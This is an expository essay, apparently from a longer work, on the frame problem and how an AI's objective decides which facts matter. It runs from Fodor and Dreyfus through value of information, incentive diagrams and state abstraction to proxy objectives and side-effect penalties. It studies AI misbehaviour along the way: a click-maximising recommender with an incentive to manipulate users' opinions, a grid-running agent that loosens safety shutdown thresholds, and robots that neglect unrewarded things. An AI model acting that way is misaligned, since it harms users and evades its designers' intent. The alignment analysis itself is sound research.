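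Nobody can calculate these quantities for everything in memory, since doing so would take more effort than it saved. Sperber and Wilson suggest that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and recall. This works because evolution and learning have made the things that come to mind easily useful on average. People notice moving objects more readily than still ones, and seeing a snake brings their beliefs about snakes to mind. The mind drops a train of thought when it stops producing new conclusions, because others are always competing for the same resources. Without that competition, a train of thought could go on for ever, as Hamlet's could.

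This is probably the best of the replies to Fodor, but it depends on a match between what comes easily to mind and what is worth thinking about. Sperber and Wilson themselves say that if the two were unrelated, the chance of hitting on something relevant would be close to nil. In people, evolution and learning have produced the match. An artificial agent has to get it from its designers or its training, so the match depends on what they selected for. Whether the attention that neural networks learn in training supplies it depends on how that training works.

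### Fridgeons

Fodor's 1987 essay also criticizes the logicians' common sense law of inertia. Researchers justified this default by observing that most things stay the same when somebody acts. Fodor invented a property to show what this observation takes for granted. A particle is a *fridgeon* at a given moment if and only if his fridge is on at that moment. Switching on the fridge therefore changes every particle in the universe by making it a fridgeon.

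A program can represent this easily, because a single axiom covers all the particles. It is harder to justify the law that most things stay the same. The law is true of most actions if one counts colours and positions, but false of switching on a fridge if one counts fridgeons. Anyone who relies on the law has already decided which properties count, and the law doesn't determine that decision.

Nelson Goodman had made a similar argument about induction in the 1950s. He defined a property, *grue*, that applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". We expect the next emerald to be green because we have already settled on green as the sensible property to reason with.

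Sperber and Wilson explain that nobody reasons about fridgeons because nothing further follows from concluding that a particle is one. If you learn that some food is refrigerated, by contrast, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have consequences of their own. Minds therefore favour properties that lead to many further conclusions, usually because a theory of causes connects them. Sperber and Wilson concede that astrology also leads to many conclusions. But they think cognition mostly serves its biological function through roughly true theories that give an organism some control over its surroundings, which counts against astrology. With this reply they have moved from what follows from a property to what a creature needs to control, such as whether its food keeps.

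### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, thought the mistake was trying to write down what is relevant at all. A designer might give a household robot a rule that water on the floor matters when someone is cleaning but not when someone is watering the garden. The robot then has to recognise which is happening. It could look for a mop, but there may be a mop in the corner while someone is filling a watering can. So it needs another rule for when a mop matters, which depends on the wider situation, and it has to recognise that situation too. If a program can identify a context only by its relevant features, and can tell which features are relevant only from a broader context, it always has to identify another context first.

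A defender of classical AI can answer that the regress must end in situations simple enough for a program to recognise by fixed signs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the defender points to the method's past successes, and the critic replies that they were all in narrow domains. A chess program's designers know in advance that only the pieces, the squares and the rules can matter, whereas people cope with situations of every kind. That contrast is now out of date, because agents built on language models work on open-ended tasks. But their developers did not achieve this by writing rules of relevance, so their success doesn't vindicate the method Dreyfus attacked.

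Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger, who held that people mostly deal with the world through practised activity and only occasionally by contemplating facts about it. An experienced cook turns down the heat when the oil begins to smoke. On this view, years of practice have made smoking oil look like something to deal with, so the cook doesn't first register a neutral fact and then work out what it means for dinner. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the frame problem as the problem of explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to relevance that changes with the context. According to Dreyfus, the problem arises partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

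Followers of this approach disagree about which machines fit it. Wheeler thinks Rodney Brooks's robots, which respond directly to what they sense, take roughly the right approach. Dreyfus objected that these robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and so avoid the problem instead of solving it. He preferred Walter Freeman's account of the brain as a dynamical system with *attractors*, patterns that its activity tends to settle into. In this account, past experience shapes the attractors, and a new situation moves the brain into one of them. The brain then responds in the way that goes with that attractor, without searching through stored facts.

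This is plausible for cooking dinner, but less helpful when somebody faces an unfamiliar problem, or when a fact from one part of life matters in another, as the audit date does on the server. Dreyfus says that in such cases our familiarity with how things behave lets us step back and figure out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia comments that he doesn't explain how. Wheeler suggests a system in which each component's influence depends on the influence of many others. That would allow any piece of information to affect any other, which is what Fodor's argument requires. But such a system could still respond to the wrong things, so the suggestion does not yet explain why people tend to respond to the right ones.

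### Needs as the source of relevance

In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Cannon observes that AI researchers usually define intelligence as something like the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition takes the goal as given and leaves out the ability to work out what the problem is. Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, starts with that ability. Enactivists hold that an organism makes sense of its world by acting in it, and that its body and surroundings determine what it finds relevant. Cannon bases a proposal for aligning AI on this idea.

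Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, develop the biological side of the view. *Relevance realization*, a term associated with co-author John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist, is the process by which an agent comes to treat some things as mattering. They start from the idea that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies. Sugar therefore matters to a bacterium that feeds on it, even though nobody assigned the bacterium an objective. An algorithm can begin only once somebody has turned a vague predicament into a well-defined problem, but organisms do this for themselves. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no formal system can completely capture relevance realization, and conclude that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computational.

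Emotions may be part of how animals pick out what is relevant. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, takes up Ronald de Sousa's proposal that emotional response is nature's solution to the problem of relevance. Emotions direct attention quickly and without effort to the features of a situation that matter. A frightened person near a ticking bomb does not consider the colour of the walls. But people can also fear something harmless, so, as with any other shortcut, we still need to explain why emotions pick out the right things as often as they do.

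The enactive view explains why anything matters to an organism, which Fodor's discussion leaves out, but it has serious gaps as an account of how an agent finds out *what* matters. A thirsty animal needs water, but thirst alone doesn't enable it to recognize a line of trees on the horizon as a sign of a river. People are also good at noticing what is relevant to a chess position or a tax return, where survival is hardly at stake. An enactivist can reply that such skills grow out of more basic ones, but then most of the explanation has to come from an account of how they grow.

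The argument that relevance is beyond computation also has weaknesses. Even if no formal system could capture relevance completely, a program might approximate it well enough to be useful, and people only approximate ideal judgements of relevance too. The argument also does not establish that an agent needs a metabolism to respond to what matters. A robot built to protect its battery has a reason to care about the bomb, in the sense that the bomb threatens its objective. R1 failed to get from that objective to the one stored fact that should have changed its plan.

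### How the task comes into it

The bomb matters in Dennett's story because R1's task is to save the battery. If its task had been to remove explosives from the room, pulling out the wagon would have been right, and removing the battery would have been the side effect. Fodor, Dreyfus and their critics could mostly accept this. They disagree about whether a mind can compute what is relevant, and about whether minds pick out what is relevant mainly through rules, shortcuts, skills or needs.

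Few of these writers explain how the task determines which facts matter. Sperber and Wilson come closest to a definition, but they measure the effect of information by the beliefs it changes, and a fact can change many beliefs without affecting what anyone should do. Dreyfus appeals to practice, and the enactivists appeal to biology. None of them gives a procedure that would use R1's objective to pick out, from the facts it knew, the fact that the bomb was on the wagon.

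## How an objective determines which facts affect a decision

Decision theory has a procedure for picking out the fact that R1 missed. It compares what the agent would do if it knew the fact with what it would do otherwise, and calculates how much the knowledge improves the agent's expected result, measured by the agent's own objective. This improvement is called the value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966. For a robot whose objective is to save its battery, learning that the bomb is on the wagon has high value because the robot would then lift the battery off before leaving, while learning the colour of the walls has no value because it wouldn't change what the robot does.

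### What a fact is worth

Let X be the fact the agent might learn, a an action, and U a measure of how well things turn out by the agent's objective. Then:

VoI(X) = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[U | a, x] − maxₐ E[U | a]

The sum is the expected result if the agent learns X before choosing. For each possible answer x, the agent takes the best action given that answer, and the sum weights the result by the probability of x. The term after the minus sign is the expected result of the best action the agent can choose without knowing X. The value of learning X can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned.

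Suppose a delivery robot can choose route A, which takes 4 minutes, or route B, which takes 6. There is a 50% chance that someone is asleep beside route A, and the robot will wake them if it goes that way. If the robot's only objective is to minimize travel time, it will choose route A either way, so knowing whether someone is asleep there has zero value for its decision.

Now suppose the objective counts waking someone as equal to 8 minutes of delay. The costs in minutes are:

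| | Nobody asleep | Someone asleep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Route B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Better route each time | 4 | 6 | 5 |

A robot that doesn't know whether anyone is asleep chooses B, which takes 6 minutes. A robot that knows can choose A when nobody is asleep and B otherwise, which takes 5 minutes on average. Knowing saves an average of 1 minute, so the robot should stop and look if looking takes 30 seconds, but not if it takes two minutes.

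A heavier penalty doesn't make the knowledge more valuable. It is still worth 1 minute when the penalty is 800 minutes, because a robot without it already takes the route that can't wake anyone. If the penalty is 2 minutes or less, the knowledge is worth nothing, because A is at least as good as B even when someone is asleep. An objective can therefore penalize waking people and still give the robot no reason to find out whether anyone is asleep. The value of the knowledge also depends on which routes are available. If B were closed and the robot had to make the delivery, it would take A at any penalty, so the knowledge would again be worth nothing.

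Suppose the people in the building count waking someone as 8 minutes, but the robot counts only time. It always takes A, which averages 8 minutes by their count when 5 is possible. An agent has no reason to look for a fact it gives no weight, so the robot has no reason to spend even a second checking for a sleeper. Its indifference can look like omission because the sleeper never comes up in its reasoning, but telling it about the sleeper wouldn't change its route.

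### A test that needs only a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to check whether a fact could have value of information without knowing any of the numbers. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram marks the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. An arrow into the decision means that the agent observes something before it decides. The test applies to any fact that the decision does not itself affect:

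1. Draw an arrow from the fact to the decision, as if the agent could observe it.
2. Hold fixed the decision and everything else the agent observes.
3. Check whether the fact could still carry information about any utility that the decision affects.

The structure of a decision problem determines whether a fact could tell the agent anything new about the parts of its objective that its decision can affect. If the fact couldn't, it has no value of information, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Otherwise, it has value for at least some probabilities and payoffs. Everitt and colleagues proved both claims for agents that make a single decision.

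Step 3 depends on a rule called d-separation. Information passes along a chain of causes and effects, or between two effects of a common cause, unless a variable in between is fixed. Information passes between two causes through a shared effect only if that effect or one of its consequences is fixed.

In the route example, the sleeper and the choice of route both affect whether someone wakes up, and the route also affects the journey time. If utility depends only on time, the only path from the sleeper to utility is sleeper → waking ← route → time → utility. The route is fixed, which blocks this path, so knowing about the sleeper has no value. If waking someone also lowers utility, there is a second path, sleeper → waking → utility. Nothing on this path is fixed, so knowing about the sleeper can be valuable.

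With a penalty of 1 minute, however, the diagram is the same and the knowledge is still worthless. Everitt and colleagues' method is most useful for ruling facts out. They acknowledge that it can't compare the strength of different incentives and that it requires knowing what causes what.

### Responding to a fact through a stand-in

An agent's behaviour can also depend on a fact that has no value of information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. Once the program knows the school, learning a student's race would not improve its predictions. But if a student had been of a different race, they might have gone to a different school, and the program would then have predicted a different grade. They call this a response incentive, meaning that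 every optimal way of making the decision responds to the variable.

The same thing can make a robot appear considerate. Suppose the household closes a door on route A whenever someone is asleep, and opening it takes the robot 3 minutes. A robot that considers only time will take A when the door is open and B when it is closed, because A would then take 7 minutes. Whether someone is asleep affects the robot's route, so that fact is relevant to it. But if someone falls asleep with the door open, the robot will still take A and wake them. To discover this, an investigator would have to vary whether someone is asleep without changing whether the door is open.

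### People as means and obstacles

An objective that doesn't mention people can also make them relevant, if they help or hinder the agent. A burglar, for example, watches a security guard closely. A robot whose objective counts only time has a reason to predict where people will stand in a corridor, because they might block its way, but not to notice that someone just off the corridor has fallen and can't get up.

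In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a program chooses which posts to show a user, and its objective is to get clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. The program may therefore have an instrumental control incentive, meaning a reason to influence those opinions in order to get clicks. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the program might show posts that provoke strong emotions. An agent can have such an incentive for a variable only if, in the diagram, a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through that variable to its utility.

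Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The program would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it would still have a reason to show posts the user likes. The predictions have to stay based on the original preferences, because if they reflect the effects of earlier posts, the program again has an incentive to change the user's opinions.

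An agent's detailed knowledge of people is therefore weak evidence that it values them. A program that maximises clicks might track a user's moods more closely than a friend would.

### Which situations an agent can treat as the same

The value of information concerns one fact at a time. State abstraction starts with complete descriptions of situations and merges those whose differences don't matter for the task. The standard criterion is bisimulation, which *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces to work by Dean, Givan and others from 1997 onwards. Two situations s and s′ may belong to the same group if, for every action a:

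- the immediate reward is the same, r(s, a) = r(s′, a);
- the probability of moving into each group C is the same, P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a).

The definition refers to the groups it defines, but there is a simple way to compute them. An algorithm first groups situations by reward alone, then splits any group whose members have different chances of leading to some other group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. The first grouping reflects only differences in immediate reward, and the splits add differences that affect later rewards.

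If the agent that has to free 50 gigabytes on a research group's server is rewarded only for freeing space, it can treat a server with a backup and a server without one as the same. If a complaint next week would also lower the reward, the agent has to distinguish between them, because deleting the folder is more likely to cause a complaint when there is no backup. Anything that makes backups fail, such as a fire in the backup machine, then matters too.

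*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of grouping views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, ignoring the wallpaper. According to *DeepMDP* (2019), merging two bisimilar situations loses no information the agent needs for its task, because each action has the same best achievable value in both. Modern systems can learn such groupings. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) trains an agent's internal summary of its situation to predict the current reward and the next summary. That training doesn't require the summary to include distracting background details.

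*Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) warns that under exact bisimulation, slight changes in the rewards or probabilities can produce very different groups. If having a backup changed the chance of a complaint by one in a million, exact bisimulation would put the two servers in different groups. Researchers therefore often measure how similar two situations are, and merge those that are close enough. But similarity is still measured by the agent's reward, so this method may merge situations whose difference barely affects the agent's objective but matters greatly to its principal.

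### A model built around reward

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of what its actions will lead to. Developers usually train such a model to predict every aspect of the next situation as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model with limited capacity should mainly capture what planning will use.

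Planning programs often estimate how good a situation is by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of whatever comes next. This step is a Bellman update:

new v(s) = E[r + γ · v(s′)]

Here v(s) is the estimated value of situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies (ways of choosing actions) and a given set of value estimates, if they produce the same updates for every combination of the two. The models can predict different next situations as long as they agree on how good the next situation is. For the robot that counts only time, a value-equivalent model could predict how long each route takes and contain nothing about sleepers.

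Grimm and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated environments, such as four connected rooms and a cart with a pole the agent has to balance. They limited each model's capacity, trained it on data from random actions, used it to find a policy, and tested that policy in the environment itself. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained for predictive accuracy, especially when capacity was very limited. The researchers think the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes the advantage as the ability to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

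The disadvantage is that a new task may depend on facts the model leaves out. If the robot's model doesn't represent sleeping people, telling the robot not to wake anyone won't help until it learns a new model. The logic-based agent that had no property for backups had the same problem, though its designer caused the omission rather than training.

A model that has to serve more uses can leave out less. As Grimm and colleagues add policies and value estimates to the required sets, fewer models satisfy the requirement, until only the true one is left. They give an upper bound on the freedom that remains in choosing the transition probabilities. With 20 situations, 5 actions and policies that cover all the actions, each independent value estimate lowers the bound by 100 dimensions, so 20 of them leave no freedom.

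### Paying for attention

Noticing and thinking about facts takes time and effort. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed that people have a limited capacity for taking in information and use it where it most helps them achieve their objective. Economists call this rational inattention. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and many versions of the theory subtract an amount from a person's payoff for each bit they take in.

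Suppose attention takes the delivery robot 1.5 minutes per bit, and its objective again counts waking someone as 8 minutes. Finding out for certain whether someone is asleep requires one bit, so it takes 1.5 minutes and saves only 1 on average. The robot could take a quick glance instead. Suppose that when nobody is there, the glance confirms it half the time, and that the robot never mistakes a sleeper for an empty space. The robot can then take A on a quarter of its journeys and save 2 minutes each time, an average of half a minute per journey. The glance provides about 0.31 bits and takes about 0.47 minutes, so it is just worthwhile. The objective therefore affects how closely an agent looks as well as where it looks.

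Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, apply similar reasoning to how people think about a problem. They call a simplified version of a problem a *construal*. A person planning a way across a living room might consider the coffee table and ignore the couch. The plan works in the construal, but the person may trip over the real couch. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a driver who thinks only about the car they are overtaking and so may crash into another one in the passing lane.

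Ho and colleagues define the value of representation of a construal c as:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the plan that looks best in the construal, and U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real task. C(c) is the number of cause-and-effect relationships the construal includes, which measures how much thinking it requires. In their mazes, each step lowers U by 1 and each obstacle considered raises C by 1. An obstacle is therefore worth considering if ignoring it would make the journey more than one step longer.

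In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They tended to report being aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would consider. In another version, with 78 people, some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. Participants then had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze, and the model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

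The model helped predict the planners' memories even after the researchers accounted for what people remember from just looking at a pattern or moving through it. To measure this, they showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route. In another experiment, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, and the model predicted which ones they would uncover and for how long. The researchers also compared their model with ten other explanations across nine measures. Removing their model from a combined statistical analysis always caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

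This is good evidence that what people pay attention to depends on what they are trying to do. But the mazes were simple, with only seven obstacles of the same kind, and in most versions people could see all the obstacles before they started moving.

### Thoughts that nobody has had yet

These theories imply a rule for when to stop thinking, a question Fodor called Hamlet's problem. An agent should stop when the expected benefit of considering anything more no longer justifies the time and effort. The rule is sensible, but an agent can apply it to a particular consideration only if it has already thought of that consideration.

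Suppose again that the robot's objective counts waking someone as 8 minutes. If it never occurs to the robot that someone might be asleep, it takes A, which averages 8 minutes with that penalty included. If it considers the possibility but can't check, it takes B, which comes to 6 minutes. If it can check, the average is 5. Considering the possibility therefore saves 2 minutes, and checking saves only 1 more. The formula for the value of information gives the 1 minute, but the robot can't use it to discover the possibility, because the formula assumes that the robot already assigns a probability to someone being asleep.

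The theory of construals has the same gap. Ho and colleagues' program finds the best construal by trying all of them. For each one, it works out the best plan and scores that plan in the full maze. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 construals, and one with a hundred would have about 10³⁰. The scoring also needs the complete description of the maze that the construal was supposed to make unnecessary. Ho and colleagues say that this search is not a description of how people think, and they leave open how people find good construals.

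An agent can partly escape the circle by learning the value of *kinds* of considerations. Someone who once deleted the only copy of a file may check for a backup before every deletion, without estimating each time what checking is worth. This works well when new situations resemble old ones and past experience included the harm in question. An agent that deleted only copies during training, with no bad results, may have learned that checking for backups is a waste of time. Decision theory gives a good account of which thoughts are worth having, but it leaves open how an agent learns to have them, which is most of Hamlet's problem.

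### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent that can do almost anything may need to know almost everything, whatever its current objective. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They show that an agent contains a world model if it can pursue any goal made up of up to n steps in sequence, and succeeds at each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term also has looser uses.

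The proof extracts the agent's world model by offering it bets. Suppose passing a sleeper wakes them 30% of the time. Ask the agent to pass a sleeper 100 times, and let it choose between two goals: waking them at most k times, or more than k times. Its first action reveals its choice. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, and it switches at around k = 30. Anyone who sees where it switches can estimate the probability of waking someone. If the true probability is P, the error is at most:

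√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.105 when n is 51 and 0.033 when n is 501. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in random environments with 20 situations and 5 actions. The models they recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. It also shows that agents with a narrower range of goals contain world models.

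This fits with Grimm and colleagues' result that a model can leave out most of the world if it serves one objective, but has to be the true model if it serves enough different objectives. It would therefore be wrong to claim that a general-purpose agent represents only what its current task requires.

The theorem has limits. Agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action don't need a world model. A capable agent may also not have learned about rare events. For P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened. The theorem also covers only the distinctions that appear in the description of situations. If that description leaves out whether anyone is asleep, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about it. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved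 a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Summaries that the world provides

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposes that the world largely determines which summaries are useful. Most details of a system have little effect on things far away from it. To predict what a gas will do to the rest of an engine, for example, it is usually enough to know its temperature, pressure and volume, not the position of every molecule. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different kinds of mind will therefore learn to use the same summaries.

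Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that supports part of this. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observations but explain them using different hidden variables. One agent can be sure that its variable is a function of whatever variable the other uses only if its own variable meets two conditions. The variable must account for everything the observations have in common, and it must be possible to work it out from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. You can work it out from any large enough part of the gas, and once you know it, measuring one part doesn't help you predict another. Wentworth and Lorell add that such a variable does not always exist.

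If the hypothesis is right, it partly answers Fodor's puzzle about fridgeons, because there would be a reason, independent of anyone's goals, to think in terms of temperature.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a blog post, argues against this that an agent's goals also affect which concepts it develops. It imagines two agents that can change the colours of pixels in a 6-by-6 grid. The first scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and the second for black pixels in the middle square and white ones around the edge. Although both have the same senses and memory limits, the post's author expects the first to develop the concept "top half" and the second the concept "middle square". A commenter argues in reply that narrow agents may use only some of the natural abstractions, but that a fully general agent would need nearly all of them.

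The reply is plausible for general agents, but even if it is right, objectives still matter for narrow ones. The grid is also unusual because its pixels start out random, so none of them predicts any other, and all the structure comes from the scoring rule. Kitchens and servers have much more structure of their own. Another post, *Natural Abstraction*, treats natural abstractions as information that many different agents would prefer to have. On that view, objectives still matter, but the combined effect of many agents' objectives matters more than any single objective.

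### Representing a fact and acting on it

A general agent may therefore represent many things that its current objective gives it no reason to consider. The objective determines which of them affect its decision. A robot that understands what wakes people up will still take route A if its only instruction is to be quick.

Testing what an agent represents requires a different experiment from testing what affects its decisions. One can test whether the robot represents sleepers by giving it a new goal that depends on them, such as not waking anyone, and seeing whether it changes its route when someone is asleep. Testing whether sleepers affect its decision under the original goal requires keeping that goal and changing only whether someone is asleep. A robot that changes its route in the first experiment may not change it in the second.

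An agent can also know how the world works without knowing the current state of its environment. An agent on the research group's server may know that deleting the only copy of a folder destroys its contents, but not know whether the folder of interview recordings is the only copy. It may have to run a command to find out, and its objective gives it a reason to do so only if the answer could change what it deletes.

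## What happens to things an objective leaves out

Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that the things an objective leaves out often end up much worse, rather than better or worse by chance. A system whose objective depends on only some of its variables, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may end up like King Midas, whose food turned to gold. This can happen even when the system has no reason to cause harm, just as a robot whose objective depends only on time has no reason to wake sleepers, or to check for them.

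### Competition for resources

Things an objective leaves out usually suffer because they use up something the agent could spend on what the objective rewards. Suppose a household robot works 10 hours a week, x of them on cleaning and y on looking after the plants. The household's utility is ln x + ln y, so halving the time spent on either job lowers utility by the same amount, about 0.69, whether the time falls from four hours to two or from four minutes to two. The robot's proxy objective, which stands in for what the household wants, rewards only x.

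| Hours cleaning (x), also the proxy score | Hours on plants (y) | Household's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | about −4.6 |

At first the proxy works well, since going from 2 hours of cleaning to 5 raises both the score and the household's utility. A household that stopped watching at that point would be satisfied. The last step in the table adds six minutes of cleaning a week, cuts plant care from six minutes to under four seconds, and lowers utility by more than the even split had provided. The robot has no goal involving plants, and it cuts their care because no other time is left to use for cleaning.

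Russell is right to say "often" rather than "always", because this outcome depends on two conditions. The first is that the robot is maximising something. If the household told it to clean for 6 hours and then stop, the plants would get 4 hours and utility would be 3.18, close to the best possible. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an Alignment Forum post, similarly argues that Russell's claim is likely to hold when an agent pushes some variables to unusual values, but less obviously when the values need only be plausible. The second condition is that cleaning and watering compete for the robot's time. If a timer watered the plants, extra cleaning wouldn't harm them.

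### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when the harm is certain in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's proxy objective includes only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world gradually and, in the long run, raises the proxy as high as possible.

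If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute the objective includes, and increase its score, so the state would not be final.

A floor can be tolerable. If the household guarantees the plants one hour a week, utility ends at ln 9 + ln 1, which is 2.20. The main theorem concerns cases where the floor is low. Take any level of utility u, however bad, any proxy that leaves something out, and any attribute it leaves out. There is always a floor low enough that optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or below in the long run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this holds if and only if the following set is compact for every u:

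{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Compactness here means, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. The household's case meets this condition if we measure x and y on a logarithmic scale. The condition fails if utility is x + y, because each hour the robot moves from plants to cleaning then adds as much utility as it removes, and the total stays at 10 however many hours the robot moves. Neglect does so much harm mostly because of diminishing returns, since the tenth hour of cleaning is worth little and the last minute of watering is worth a great deal.

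The theorem is about the long run and doesn't specify when the damage starts. In the paper's illustration, a program recommends content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two of these the proxy includes, but in the case the paper traces in detail, it rises first.

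Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that writing an objective that avoids these problems once and for all would take a prohibitive amount of information if the agent is very capable. They consider objectives that score outcomes and not the actions leading to them. Their lower bound on the information needed is roughly the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before reaching one the agent can bring about. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. In one of their examples, an agent runs an electricity grid and loses points for outages, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. A designer can patch any such loophole after finding it, but there are too many to find in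 advance.

The bound grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any given outcome becomes harder to attain, but it isn't always prohibitive. In the simplest version of the model, if one outcome in a hundred is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result half the time, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The argument also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about others, except perhaps a cluster of similar ones. People's preferences seem more regular than that, since someone who minds a broken vase will probably mind a broken window. The estimate in terabytes is therefore unreliable, but the general worry about fixed objectives doesn't depend on it.

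Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the second, the person keeps updating the proxy. If the household starts with 2 hours of cleaning and 8 of plant care, an extra hour of cleaning is worth more, so the person should reward cleaning, then reassess and stop when it reaches 5 hours. Updating requires a robot that doesn't waste resources, doesn't obstruct the updates and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But holding everything unmentioned fixed is hard when nobody has a list of it, and updating works only if the person notices the plants wilting.

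### Side effects and the frame problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Changes like these, which the objective neither rewards nor penalizes, are called side effects.

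*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) notes in a footnote that the difficulty of avoiding side effects seems related to the frame problem. Logicians needed frame axioms for almost everything an action leaves unchanged, and a robot's designer would need a similarly impractical list of penalties for changing almost anything the robot *should* leave unchanged. The logicians' solution was the law of inertia, a default assumption that things stay the same unless something changes them. The matching default for values would be a general penalty for changing things. There is some reason to trust this default, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. But the law of inertia is only a prediction, and a vase mostly stays put whether or not a program predicts it, while a penalty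 for disturbing the vase has to compete with the robot's reward for its task, such as moving a box.

### Two penalties for changing the world

Such a penalty, often called an impact measure, compares the actual state with a baseline. The starting state is a poor baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it would have been an irreversible change from the starting state. A better baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

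Krakovna and colleagues measure the distance from the baseline by what the agent can no longer reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_z max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, and z runs over all |S| possible states. R(s; z) measures how easily the agent could get from s to z, from 1 if it is already there down to 0 if it can't get there. The agent's reward at each step is its task reward minus β times the penalty d, where β sets the penalty's weight. After breaking a vase, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Making an omelette also makes the states with whole eggs unreachable, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty.

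In one gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, the shortest way to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays for good. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took a slightly longer way and pushed the box to the side. A cruder penalty, which depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed because pushing the box in either direction made an exact return impossible, so both moves received the maximum penalty.

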